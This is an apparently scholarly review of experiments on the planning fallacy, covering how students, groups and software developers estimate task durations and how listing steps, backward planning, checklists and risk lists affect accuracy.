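For the fifth study, Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 new students as observers to predict when the 41 students in the control group would finish the tutorial. Each control student had three observers, who all saw the student's deadline and prediction. One also saw the student's written thoughts, another saw the student's report of how early they usually finished, and the third saw both.

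The observers predicted on average that the students would take 8.5 days, while the students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers were too pessimistic and no more accurate than the students. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past when they listed their thoughts, compared with 2 percent of the students.

However, better use of the past explains only a small part of the difference. Observers who had seen the student's thoughts but not his record predicted 8.0 days, compared with 8.8 for those who had seen only the record. More than half of the observers without the record, who were deciding whether to believe the student, mentioned problems he might run into, but only a tenth of the students, who were working out how to finish the tutorial, had done so.

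Observers don't have the same advantage when predicting hours of work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study in which people estimated that they would take about as long to build a computer stand as the average person would. In another, very experienced users of a voicemail system were even more optimistic about how long novices would need than the novices were. People with moderate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they could still remember learning the system. An outsider may have good reasons to doubt a colleague's promised date but still have little idea how many hours the job will take.

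### Deadlines and incentives

The time students took to finish depended more on their deadlines than they expected. In the second study, 62 students had schoolwork due in 12.9 days on average. They predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days on average, but took 11.0. Their predictions were therefore about five days too early on average, while assuming that they would finish on the day of the deadline would have been about two days too late.

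The tutorial experiment shows that the deadline caused some of the delay. Students with an extra week finished the same hour's work 4.8 days later than the others. They partly anticipated this, predicting finish times 4.0 days later than the others did.

Buehler and colleagues note that these students may have had little to lose by missing their own forecasts as long as they met the deadline. People might forecast more carefully when others are relying on the date.

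How close a deadline feels may also affect how optimistic people are. *The Hourglass Is Half Full or Half Empty* (2005) reported that groups who thought they had little time left for a course project were less optimistic about it than groups who thought they had a lot, although both had the same amount of time. The finding needs independent support, because journals retracted several of the first author's later papers for fraud, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out.

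In the anagram experiment, offering people money for accurate predictions nearly removed the average bias. They could earn $2 for a prediction within a minute of the actual time and $4 for one within 30 seconds. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, they tended to predict too much time, and their predictions were less accurate than a control group's. Asking for worst-case dates for the theses also reduced the average bias without reducing the errors.

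Wanting to finish quickly can lead people to predict a shorter time even when their effort can't affect it. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people predicted how long a bowl would take to fill with tap water. Among those motivated to finish fast, people with a strong desire for control predicted shorter times, although they could only watch.

People can also meet a forecast by changing the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen mention a company that paid its project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates. The next year the estimates were much more accurate, but productivity had fallen. The leaders had raised their estimates to figures they were almost sure not to exceed, then filled the spare time with extra testing, training and documentation. The company soon dropped the bonus.

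In the tutorial experiment, by contrast, the forecast seems to have had little effect on when students finished. Those who connected their past experience with the forecast predicted a date 1.5 days later than the control group did, but finished at about the same time.

### Predicting in groups

People are more sceptical about other people's plans than about their own, but discussing a group project made predictions more optimistic in three studies by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), reported in *Collaborative planning and prediction*. Individuals' predictions were already too optimistic, and the predictions that groups made after a discussion were even more so. The researchers attributed the difference to discussion making people think even more about what would help them succeed.

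In *Is your time always running out?*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2005) explains that two of the studies followed business students through lengthy projects and the third used a puzzle. After the discussions, the participants' notes focused on things like their own skill and their team-mates' apparent ability. The researchers had told the groups doing the puzzle how long other groups had taken, but the groups did not make enough use of this distributional information and still underestimated their time.

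An earlier set of experiments shows that people predicting how long a laboratory puzzle will take them can err in either direction. *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002), a master's thesis that Buehler supervised, reports that groups in the first study overestimated how long they would take to complete a puzzle together. In the next study, Messervey told the groups how long earlier participants had taken and paid them to finish quickly, and they tended to underestimate. Because she changed both things at once, we can't tell which of them mattered.

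Buehler and colleagues suggest collecting individual forecasts and combining them instead of holding a discussion. This avoids the optimism that discussion adds, but it can't remove a bias that everyone shares. For example, the average of the thesis students' best estimates was still three weeks too early.

Discussion can also improve forecasts. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software professionals estimated a project alone, then in small groups, and then alone again. Their estimates became higher and more realistic after the discussion, apparently because the groups thought of more activities the project would need. The professionals may have forgotten more work when estimating alone than students planning a puzzle or a course project did, and so had more to remind each other of.

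Of these studies, the ones with business students come closest to how organisations plan. But unlike the planners of a railway or a power station, the students had no budget to win, no contractors to supervise and no politicians who might change the design. Their forecasts show that a group can be too optimistic without any of these pressures, but not how much of a railway's cost overrun comes from the same optimism.

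### Short tasks and large ones

*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed studies in which people predicted how long tasks would take. The review found no general tendency to underestimate, although larger software projects did tend to overrun. In the studies that measured accuracy, the average error was typically 20 to 30 percent.

Part of the explanation is that many of these studies measured working time, whereas Buehler and colleagues measured finishing dates. The control group finished the tutorial 1.3 days later than they predicted, but it took only about an hour of work, so underestimating the working time could account for at most about an hour of the delay. Most of their error must have been in predicting when they would do the tutorial.

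Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also point out that laboratory tasks are usually short and hold few surprises. Someone assembling furniture at home may find that the screws don't fit, or that a friend who came to help gets in the way. Experimenters normally prevent such problems. If unlikely problems are a main cause of late projects, participants in these experiments have little chance to be late.

The selection effect matters too, because people can turn down a job in everyday life but not in an experiment. A couple will probably start repainting their kitchen cabinets if they imagine it will be quick, but they may keep the old colour if they realise they have to remove the doors, sand and prime them, and apply three coats of paint.

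Task size also seems to matter, since people tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. But this pattern is hard to establish, because it can appear by chance when tasks are classed as small or large by how long they took. Suppose a manager predicts 100 hours for each of several identical jobs, and by luck half take 80 hours and half take 120. If he calls the 120-hour jobs "large" and the 80-hour jobs "small", he will find that large jobs overrun by 20 percent and small ones finish 20 percent early.

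Now suppose that every job takes exactly 100 hours, but that the predictions are 80 for half of them and 120 for the rest. If a researcher measures size by the prediction, the "small" jobs overrun by 25 percent and the "large" ones finish 17 percent early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies and found that the results differed in this way. All seven that measured size by the actual time or cost found more underestimation for larger tasks, while those that used the predicted time or budget found little or no underestimation of larger tasks.

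Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the size of the task themselves. In one experiment, people predicted how long they would take to count the sheets in stacks of paper, and were more optimistic about the larger stacks. Other such experiments have given similar results, so the effect seems to be real, though weaker than many project records suggest.

A likely reason is that people's answers vary less than the tasks do. This can also make people optimistic about short periods when they are asked how much they can do in a given time, rather than how long a task will take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked students how many pages they could read in a given time. Students with five minutes predicted four pages and those with 30 minutes predicted only ten, so the first group expected to read more than twice as fast as the second.

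Whether a duration counts as long depends on the other durations people are judging. In an experiment on time perception, people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for as long as they thought it had appeared. When 847 milliseconds was the longest interval in the set, they held the key too briefly. A week later, when it was the shortest in a new set, the same people held the key too long. An experimenter who gives people tasks of 5 and 15 minutes may therefore find that they underestimate the longer one, but could infer little from this about how they would forecast a year-long project.

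## Experiments on listing the steps before estimating

If people underestimate tasks because they forget parts of them, listing the parts first should make their estimates more accurate. Psychologists have tested this by having some people list or read the parts of a task before estimating how long it will take, while others estimate straight away. Seeing the parts often lengthens the estimate, but researchers can tell whether the longer estimate is more accurate only if they also measure how long the task takes, and in several of these experiments nobody did the task.

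### Presents, dates and documents

Kruger and Evans published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2004. In one, people predicted how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy presents for expected to take longer than those who made no list. In other experiments, people imagined getting ready for a date with someone they had recently met, or estimated how long they would take to format a document. Listing the changes the document needed, such as italics, punctuation and special characters, lengthened people's estimates and made them less likely to underestimate the time.

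The date was imaginary, so nobody could compare those estimates with actual times. The formatting result is more informative because it shows that estimates became less biased as well as longer. But Peetz, Buehler and colleagues point out in *Bigger Not Better* (2015) that Kruger and Evans's lists did not usually improve discrimination, which is how well predictions separate slow people from quick ones. If a fast typist and a slow one both expect to take six minutes, and a list leads both to say nine, the average may be more accurate, but a manager still can't tell from their estimates who should get an urgent document.

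Kruger and Evans found that listing the steps made less difference for tasks with few steps. This fits their explanation, since a person is unlikely to forget much of a task that has only two or three steps. But the result doesn't prove the explanation, because a long list may also make a job look big to someone who had already thought of everything on it.

In most later experiments, listing the steps lengthened people's estimates. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, cite six articles that generally found this, including Min and Arkes (2012), and two that found no effect. They add that the longer estimates helped when people had been underestimating. In Kruger and Evans's experiments, participants' predictions were always too low to begin with, so the results don't show what a list does to an estimate that is already about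 right.

### Lists of future expenses

Peetz and her colleagues tested this on predictions of spending, which are too low for some purposes and roughly right for others. In their first experiment, students listed what they expected to buy in the coming week, with prices, and then predicted their total spending. A control group predicted first and listed afterwards, so that any effect of the list on what people bought would be the same in both groups. A week later, the students reported what they had spent. Further experiments repeated the test for a week, a weekend, a vacation and an event of the participant's choice.

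| | Predicted without a list | Actual | Predicted after a list | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | $83 | $131 | $170 | $173 |
| Week (repeated) | $112 | $150 | $179 | $180 |
| Weekend | $60 | $73 | $117 | $79 |
| Vacation | $416 | $489 | $624 | $517 |
| Single event | $48 | $51 | $105 | $80 |

Making a list raised the average prediction by at least half in every case. For the week, this almost exactly corrected a large underestimate. For the weekend, the vacation and the single event, predictions were 6 to 19 percent too low without a list and 21 to 49 percent too high with one.

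Students predicted their weekly totals well even though their lists were often wrong. In the first experiment, they listed about four purchases and later reported making about four, but they had foreseen only half of the purchases they made. A student who listed a haircut and a birthday present might skip the haircut and buy mittens, and the total could still be right. Listing purchases also did not consistently make it easier to tell big spenders from small ones. For the weekend, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was 0.80 without a list and 0.19 with one, but in the repeated test, which covered a week, it was higher with a list.

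Nearly half of the students in the first experiment never reported their spending, and the rest relied on memory. Spending is also an imperfect stand-in for time, because a forgotten purchase only adds its price to the total, whereas a forgotten step can delay all the steps after it. Still, Peetz and colleagues give the clearest evidence that making a list tends to raise all estimates, not just the low ones, so whether it helps depends on how wrong people were before.

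### Estimating each part separately

Decomposition goes further than unpacking, since the person estimates every part and adds up the results. In *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation* (Forsyth and Burt, 2006), 40 students planned and then did six office jobs. They had to proofread three pages, deliver eight letters, find out the state of four rivers by telephone, subtract five bills from a balance, buy a candy bar and put 20 job applications in alphabetical order. Each job was meant to take three to eight minutes. Half the students allotted a separate time to each of the first three jobs and a single time to the other three together, and the other half did the reverse. A researcher behind a partition timed them without their knowledge.

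The students tended to allow too much time. In results published in 2008, their separate estimates were 9 and 10 percent too high for the two sets of jobs, while single estimates were 2 and 5 percent too high. Another experiment in the 2008 article used work that people tended to underestimate. Single estimates were 13 and 26 percent too low, and separate estimates were 0 and 8 percent too low. Separate estimates added up to more time in both experiments, which made the forecasts worse for the work people tended to overestimate and better for the work they tended to underestimate.

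Forgetting can't easily explain the difference for the six office jobs. Every student had a sheet describing all of them, so those who gave a single time for three jobs had the same reminders as those who gave a separate time for each. The researchers first suspected rounding, because people usually estimate short tasks in multiples of five minutes. Suppose three errands take four minutes each, or 12 in total. Rounding each to the nearest five minutes gives a total of 15, while rounding only the total gives 10. Rounding this way can make a single estimate wrong by up to two and a half minutes, but the sum of three estimates wrong by up to seven and a half.

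In a later experiment, people marked their estimates on a line instead of naming a number, so they had no reason to round. Their estimates for the parts still added up to more than their estimates for the whole task, so rounding is probably not the main cause of the difference. A more likely cause is that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and splitting a long task turns it into several short ones.

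Forsyth and Burt also grouped the comparisons in Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie's 2005 review by how long the tasks took. People had underestimated 10 of the 18 tasks that took less than an hour and 11 of the 13 that took a day or more. The longest were honours theses, for which students had predicted a finishing date rather than their hours of work. If estimating the steps separately only raises the forecast, it is about as likely to harm as to help accuracy for a half-hour job, but it should usually help for tasks that take days.

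The order in which people estimate the parts may matter too. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song and a radio news report, each about three minutes long, with a questionnaire in between. Afterwards they estimated, one after another, how long each of the three parts had taken and then how long the whole session had taken. Their estimates for the parts were too high in total, while their estimates for the session were too low by a similar proportion. The parts should have added up to less than the session, which also included time spent reading instructions.

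People tended to overestimate the length of the news report but not the song. Those who heard the news first also gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole session, apparently because their first answer anchored the later ones. This suggests that estimating a short part first might lengthen the estimate of a whole task without making anyone think harder about what the task involves. But these people were judging how long past events had lasted. Anchoring on a first answer also can't explain Kruger and Evans's shopping result, since those participants had listed people, not times.

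Splitting a task into parts does not always raise the total estimate. In an experiment with a computer stand, Byram (1997) found that breaking the task down had no effect on people's predictions. The median estimates were 25 minutes for the table, 15 for the keyboard tray and 15 for the monitor stand, which add up to 55 minutes, compared with a median of 60 for the whole stand. This comparison is rough because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up. Perhaps listing the parts made little difference because there were only three, all visible in the finished stand.

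### Which parts the list names

Kruger and Evans let people write their own lists, but Hadjichristidis and colleagues chose which parts to mention, to test their view that a list works by drawing attention to particular parts. They gave 152 Italian students a plain and a formatted copy of a dictionary entry and asked how many minutes it would take to make the plain copy match the formatted one. One version of the question mentioned italics and boldface "among other things"; people regard these as quick to add. Another mentioned special phonetic characters, which people regard as slow to add, and a third mentioned no particular part.

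In a second task, 101 students imagined that they had just come back from jogging and had a date that evening. The question mentioned either taking off their running clothes, putting on the outfit they had chosen, or no particular step. Students don't normally think of either step as a separate part of getting ready. Another group of 125 did the same task, but with steps that students do normally think of, showering and getting dressed.

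| Average estimate in minutes | Quick or late part named | No part named | Slow or early part named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 6.2 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Date, unusual steps | 48.8 | 57.8 | 74.5 |
| Date, ordinary steps | 58.1 | 49.3 | 65.2 |

The averages for the date give men and women equal weight, because women expected to take much longer and there were few men.

Mentioning the quick changes clearly shortened the formatting estimates. Mentioning the slow ones seemed to lengthen them, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for students' computer skills and for multiple comparisons. So the evidence that a badly chosen list can lower an estimate is stronger than the evidence that a well-chosen one can raise it.

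In the date scenario, students who read about the outfit listed slightly more activities, when they wrote down what they had been thinking of, than students who had read about no particular step. So they had not forgotten the earlier steps, but they allowed only 8.7 minutes for each activity, compared with 12.9. In a follow-up with 67 people at the University of Leeds, those who read about the running clothes reported picturing the preparations more fully than those who read about the outfit. This supports the idea that people imagine steps still ahead of them in more detail, and that the detail makes the steps seem longer.

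The result for ordinary steps is less convincing. The differences were not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that naming these steps has no effect. However, both groups that read about an ordinary step gave higher estimates than the group that did not, and mentioning the shower raised the average by 16 minutes, almost as much as mentioning the running clothes had. It is also odd that "putting on" a chosen outfit should lower estimates while getting dressed, much the same activity, seemed if anything to raise them. A larger experiment might well find that naming ordinary steps lengthens estimates too.

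None of these students formatted the entry or went on the date, so we can't tell which estimates were most accurate. But the results give planners a reason to be careful with lists that someone else wrote. A contractor could make a job sound short without lying by mentioning only the quick parts.

### Planning when to do the work

A plan can also specify when and where a person will carry out each step. Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin found in 2003 that making such a plan can lead people to predict even earlier finishing dates, although their predictions were already too optimistic.

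This seems to conflict with Kruger and Evans's findings, but a list and a timetable give a planner different information. A shopper who lists the 12 people he has to buy presents for sees how much he has to do. If he then decides to visit two shops on Saturday morning and a third on Sunday, he has a finish date that depends on his being free both days and the shops having what he wants. The timetable leaves no time for interruptions such as a cold or a visit from his parents, and it may make him too confident that the weekend will go as planned.

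Some practitioners recommend planning backwards, from the finished task to the present. Wiese and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In one, 232 students imagined having a date at eight in the evening and wrote down what they would do in each half hour from two in the afternoon. Those who planned backwards from eight expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 minutes for those who planned forwards and 45 for those who could plan in either direction. In another experiment, students imagined having two weeks to write a 12-page paper, with extra marks for each day it was early. The backward planners expected to finish 2.3 days before the deadline, compared with 3.4 and 3.8 days in the other groups.

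The last experiment compared predictions with what happened. People recruited online each chose a real project, such as renovating a bathroom or writing performance reports, that they had to finish within two weeks and hoped to finish as soon as possible. Of the 187 who made a plan, 125 later reported finishing.

| Days before the deadline | Backward planning | Forward planning | No set direction |
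|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted finish | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Actual finish | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Predicted minus actual | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Backward planning almost removed the average bias, but roughly half of the reduction came from finishing the work sooner rather than from predicting a later finish. The backward planners predicted finishing about two thirds of a day later than the average of the other two groups, and they finished about three quarters of a day earlier. The researchers attribute the reduction to the predictions because the difference in actual finishing dates could easily have been chance. But among the people who finished, the difference in predictions could easily have been chance too. Individual errors also remained large, with a standard deviation of 2.6 days among the backward planners, the same as in the group that planned in no set direction.

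It isn't clear why planning backwards leads to later predictions. Wiese and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar order disrupts people's usual tendency to imagine everything going well, so they notice extra steps and obstacles. Backward planners reported more new insights in three of the four experiments. In the experiment with the imaginary date, they listed about 13 steps, compared with fewer than 12 in the other groups. But in the two experiments with real projects, they did not reliably list more steps or expect more obstacles.

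A simpler possibility is anchoring, in which people who start planning at the deadline make predictions close to it. This would explain why, across the four experiments, backward planners expected to start and finish later but did not expect to do more hours of work. If they had discovered forgotten work, their estimates of working time should have risen. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring is the whole explanation, because backward planners wrote out every step between the deadline and the present before making a prediction.

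The people who planned forwards wrote out the steps of their project in detail and still expected to finish almost two days earlier than they did, so listing the steps is not enough to remove optimism about finishing dates. The experiment had no group that predicted without making a plan, so it cannot show whether listing the steps reduced their optimism or increased it.

### Imagining what could go wrong

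A list of steps usually leaves out the things that might interrupt them, but imagining those interruptions may not change people's estimates much. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) had people write pessimistic scenarios in which their tasks went less smoothly than planned. The participants' predictions stayed much the same, so they evidently did not see the scenarios as a reason to expect delays.

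Thinking about possible problems before estimating has had mixed results. Wiese and colleagues report that telling people to consider possible problems or surprises did not change their predictions in experiments by Byram and by Pamela Hinds. But in work by Peetz, Buehler and Wilson (2010), people who concentrated on potential obstacles predicted later finishing dates.

Motivated reasoning may explain some of the failures. A student who wants to finish an essay by Thursday can admit that his computer might break, then tell himself that it never has. Wiese and colleagues note that people may be less inclined to dismiss obstacles if they picture themselves doing the task from an outside observer's perspective, which is consistent with how observers behaved in the tutorial experiment. People may also correctly judge that each problem they imagine is unlikely, and leave their forecasts unchanged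 without considering the chance that at least one will happen.

Peetz, Buehler and Wilson proposed that thinking concretely about a task lengthens people's predictions if they think about obstacles and shortens them if they think about their plans. This would reconcile Buehler and Griffin's results with experiments in which detail made people more cautious. They also suggested that real tasks draw attention to obstacles and imaginary ones to plans. This suggestion is harder to accept, because the students who thought aloud about real school projects in the 1994 study hardly ever mentioned problems.

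### When listing the parts helps

Some experiments have found no benefit from listing steps. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys, one of which asked them to break down a to-do list. Workers given that survey did so, but this did not measurably reduce the planning fallacy. The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. A to-do list is also already partly broken down, so someone who has written "buy stamps, phone the dentist, pay the rent" has few steps left to uncover.

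Lists seem most likely to help when a task has many parts, some of them slow and easy to overlook, and the person would otherwise allow too little time. A couple planning a wedding, for example, may think first of the ceremony and the meal and forget the seating plan, the licence and the guests who don't reply. A haircut has few steps to forget, so listing them adds little and may lead someone to allow too much time. Before relying on a list, a planner can compare some past estimates with the actual times. If those estimates were too low, a longer one will probably be better. If they were about right, a long list is a weak reason to raise the new estimate.

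Unpacking may help less with tasks in the distant future, a finding Wiese and colleagues cite from a thesis by Moher (2012). People tend to think about distant events in general terms, so perhaps a list written a year ahead stays general too. It might include only "arrange the catering", while a person doing it next week would think of the deposit, the vegetarian menu and the delivery time. This is discouraging for large projects, because planners usually have to estimate them years before the work is done.

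The kind of uncertainty may also matter. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reports that unpacking raised time estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it came from chance. A roofer faces this kind of uncertainty about whether it will rain on the day he starts work, but not about how many rotten beams lie under the old tiles, because he could find out by lifting some of them. The poster does not compare the estimates with actual completion times, so the higher ones may not have been more accurate. If the finding holds up, listing the steps would do least where the planner could resolve the uncertainty by checking. This would make some sense for the roofer, since writing "replace rotten beams" on a list does not tell him whether there are two or 20.

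## Studies of software developers' estimates

Many participants in the experiments on listing steps were students, and some of their tasks were imaginary. Software developers estimate real work as part of their jobs, and their employers often record both the estimate and the hours worked. The work ranges from repairs that take an afternoon to projects that last years. Researchers can also give several teams the same specification and compare their estimates with the hours it took to build the system.

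Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) argue in *Software effort estimation terminology* that the industry uses its terms so loosely that figures for accuracy are hard to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks a job will most likely take 100 hours, her manager budgets 120, and the sales department quotes a price based on 90. If the job takes 110 hours, it has overrun by 10 percent, come in 8 percent under or overrun by 22 percent, depending on which figure the company recorded as the estimate.

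### Small tasks and large projects

*Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (Jørgensen, 2010) puts the average effort overrun of software projects at about 30 percent. But small jobs dominated the software data in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review, and developers' estimates for these were about right or too high. Among projects of at least 100 work hours, the median overrun was about 20 percent.

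A hundred hours is only two and a half weeks' work for one person, so overruns are common even in projects far smaller than a railway. Larger projects have more parts to forget and more chances of a serious problem. Some of the difference could come from how researchers measure size. If they count a project as large when it takes at least 100 hours, the large group includes a job estimated at 90 hours that takes 130 but not one estimated at 130 that takes 90. The median does not reflect the minority of IT projects with extreme cost overruns.

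Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that in several software studies, people who estimated their own tasks were more accurate than those who estimated someone else's, and no more optimistic. Students predicting when they would finish an assignment were more optimistic than their observers, but they were forecasting a date rather than hours of work. Developers forecasting hours can use what they know about how they will solve the problem.

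Developers' realistic estimates are often close to their best case. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, a quarter of the participants gave the same figure for their realistic estimate and for an estimate that assumed nothing would go wrong. Asking software professionals for an ideal-case estimate before the most likely one raised their most likely estimates by 30 percent and made them more realistic, even though the professionals had learned nothing new about the project.

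### Ranges that are too narrow

People can make estimates that are about right on average and still be far too sure of them. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate a range of possible times, with probabilities, for writing whole programs and their parts. Almost half of the actual times fell in the lowest or highest 1 percent of the students' ranges, compared with about 2 percent if the ranges had been right.

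Breaking the projects into parts did not make the ranges more realistic, nor did training in estimation or changing the wording or order of the questions. The ranges improved only with a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits. Connolly and Dean attribute the narrow ranges to incomplete search, which suggests that the students thought of only some of the ways the work could go.

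The effect of decomposition on the students' best estimates is less clear. Jørgensen (2004), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, reports that it improved accuracy in one of Connolly and Dean's two experiments and made no difference in the other. His later book with Halkjelsvik describes the decomposed estimates as higher but less accurate. Connolly and Dean concluded that the best level of detail may depend on the task, the person and how the estimate is requested.

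Working developers are overconfident too, though less so than these students. Jørgensen reports that the ranges they are 90 percent sure of contain the actual effort only 60 to 70 percent of the time. Showing them their own record may not correct this. In a study described by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, developers who could easily see how accurate their past estimates had been remained strongly overconfident about their current tasks. Other developers, given the same records, judged the uncertainty much more realistically. They knew less about how the work would be done, so they had little except the record to go on.

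### Estimating the parts or the whole

Software companies call decomposition bottom-up estimation. In top-down estimation, a team estimates the project as a whole, for example by comparing it with one it has finished. This doesn't always mean taking the outside view, because a team that can't think of a similar project may guess.

Jørgensen compared bottom-up and top-down estimation at a large consultancy in Norway. He paid for seven teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers, to estimate two of the company's projects that they knew nothing about. Each team estimated one project bottom-up and the other top-down. Project A took 1,340 hours and Project B took 766.

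| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effort | 1,340 hours | 766 hours |
| Average bottom-up estimate | 1,406 hours | 999 hours |
| Average top-down estimate | 1,413 hours | 1,191 hours |
| Average bottom-up error in either direction | 23% | 31% |
| Average top-down error in either direction | 45% | 55% |

The errors are percentages of the actual effort. Jørgensen's text gives the average top-down estimate for Project B as 1,091 hours, but the four estimates he lists average 1,191.

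The bottom-up estimates were clearly closer, but with seven teams the difference could easily be due to chance, and Jørgensen did not test it for statistical significance. The study's design also favoured the bottom-up method, because the teams had about 90 minutes for it and 60 for top-down estimation, which most of them were not used to.

Two of the top-down teams remembered similar projects and knew how many hours those had taken, and both were only 12 percent off. The other five were off by 67 percent on average. The two more accurate teams do not seem to have been unusually good estimators in general, since their bottom-up estimates for the other project were off by 14 and 40 percent. Jørgensen concluded that companies should estimate bottom-up unless they have experience of very similar projects or can look them up.

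The teams had trouble finding similar past projects. The company had an online database of completed projects, but it wasn't designed for finding similar ones, and no team found a useful comparison there. The teams spent nearly a fifth of their top-down discussion searching for similar projects. They also had trouble judging whether an earlier project was the same size, because they had no standard measure of size and had to compare numbers of screens and interfaces.

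Basing an estimate on a single similar project can also lead to errors. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a government organisation that finished a software project smoothly with an exceptionally skilled team, then used the hours it took as the estimate for the next, fairly similar project. The new project had a more ordinary team and overran badly, and the organisation had to cut its scope.

Bottom-up estimation had a different advantage. About half of the bottom-up discussion dealt with understanding the project and its specification, compared with less than a third of the top-down discussion. But the figures for the parts were often guesses. In one discussion, a project leader suggested 40 hours for a piece of programming, and a developer replied that each of the eight screens would need a day or two. They multiplied eight by 14 hours to get 112, then agreed on 100. Neither mentioned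 how long any earlier screen had taken.

Knowing more about the technical work did not make the estimates noticeably better either. In four cases, at least one member of the team claimed very good knowledge of how to build the system. These teams gave much narrower ranges, but the actual effort fell within the range only once. In the other ten cases, it did so five times. These numbers are small, but they fit Kahneman and Tversky's warning that knowing a project closely can make people too confident.

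In an earlier study, Moløkken-Østvold found the opposite. Jørgensen reports that the software professionals who estimated bottom-up were more over-optimistic and less accurate than those who estimated top-down.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In both, the bottom-up estimates were lower on average, though only slightly in Jørgensen's. His teams tended to estimate too high, perhaps because both projects were smaller than the company's usual ones, so lower estimates were generally more accurate. They were less accurate in Moløkken-Østvold's study, where participants estimated too low. It is surprising that decomposition lowered the estimates, since estimates of the parts of office jobs had added up to more than estimates of the whole. The reason may be that a software team has to work out the parts for itself and can leave some out.

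Companies can also estimate work with a formula that uses details of the project. Jørgensen found 15 studies that compared experts' estimates of software work with those of formal models. The experts did better in five, the models did better in five, and there was no difference in the other five. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write that complicated models tend to do no better than simple ones, because the effect of factors such as task size varies so much between workplaces. They suggest short formulas based on a workplace's own records. For example, a teacher estimating marking time might allow ten minutes to prepare, five for each multiple-choice test and 15 for each essay.

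### Checklists

A checklist of activities can remind a team of work it would otherwise leave out, such as testing, documentation or moving old data. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that estimates were on average 10 percent too low for projects that used checklists and 38 percent too low for those that did not. The figures come from *Using Project Experience to Increase Software Estimation Accuracy* (Furulund and Moløkken-Østvold, 2007).

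The finding comes from interviews with the managers of 18 recent projects at a Norwegian consultancy, and nobody had assigned projects to use a checklist or not. Managers who use checklists may be more careful in other ways, or may run more routine projects. The research also linked smaller overruns to frequent contact with the customer and to contracts that shared the risk, and it would be hard to separate these influences with only 18 projects. The gap of 28 percentage points is therefore probably a poor guide to what a checklist would do for another company.

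Checklists may still help. According to an article on the software site InfoQ, a checklist tailored to the company should make estimates more realistic because people forget fewer activities, are more likely to allow enough for risk, and reuse earlier experience. In a later experiment with students, checklists and group discussions each improved estimates, in different ways.

Planning poker is a common way to organise such a discussion. Each developer writes an estimate on a card, and they all show their cards at once so that the first speaker doesn't influence the others. Those with the highest and lowest estimates then explain their reasoning. The developer with the highest estimate may have thought of work that the others missed. The group then estimates again, usually for no more than three rounds. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of a real software project in which this reduced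 the median error from 50 to 33 percent.

### Looking for risks

Listing what might go wrong may not make a team's estimate more cautious. In four experiments, Jørgensen asked some people to list up to three risks and others to list more or to search more thoroughly. Developers in Ukraine and Vietnam then estimated a small web system for seminar invitations, and developers in Poland estimated a database of research studies. Project managers in Norway judged how likely next year's project management conference was to succeed.

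| Participants | Average number of risks (short / long list) | Median estimate (short / long list) | Median chance of success (short / long list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 hours | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 hours | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 hours | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

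In every experiment that asked for an estimate, the people with longer lists gave lower estimates. They were at least as confident of meeting them as the others were of meeting theirs, though they should have been less confident because their estimates were lower.

None of the three differences in the estimates was statistically significant by itself. When they are pooled by Stouffer's method, a standard way of combining such results, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the expected direction about 6 percent of the time. For confidence in success, the figure is about 2 percent. So there is fairly good evidence that long lists made people more confident, and weaker evidence that they lowered estimates. The number of risks may not be the only cause of these differences. In Vietnam, for example, the group with the longer lists also spent at least five minutes recalling what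 had gone wrong on similar tasks.

Nobody built the seminar system, so there is no way to tell whether the lower estimates for it were less accurate. But four companies had already built nearly the same database as the one in the Polish experiment, and their median effort was about 700 hours. Compared with that figure, both groups' estimates were far too low, and those from the group with the longer lists were lower still.

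Connecting the new database to the organisation's existing ones was one of the three risks that the Polish developers most often ranked first. It had also been a major reason for overruns when the companies built the system. The developers therefore foresaw one of the main difficulties, yet they typically estimated less than half the hours the companies had needed.

Jørgensen suggests several reasons why listing more risks might make people feel safer. One is that studying the risks may give them an illusion of control. In all three experiments with developers, those who made longer lists were more likely to rate themselves good or very good at building the system. In Ukraine, 74 percent of them did, compared with 64 percent of those who made shorter lists, although the two groups had rated their general skill about equally beforehand.

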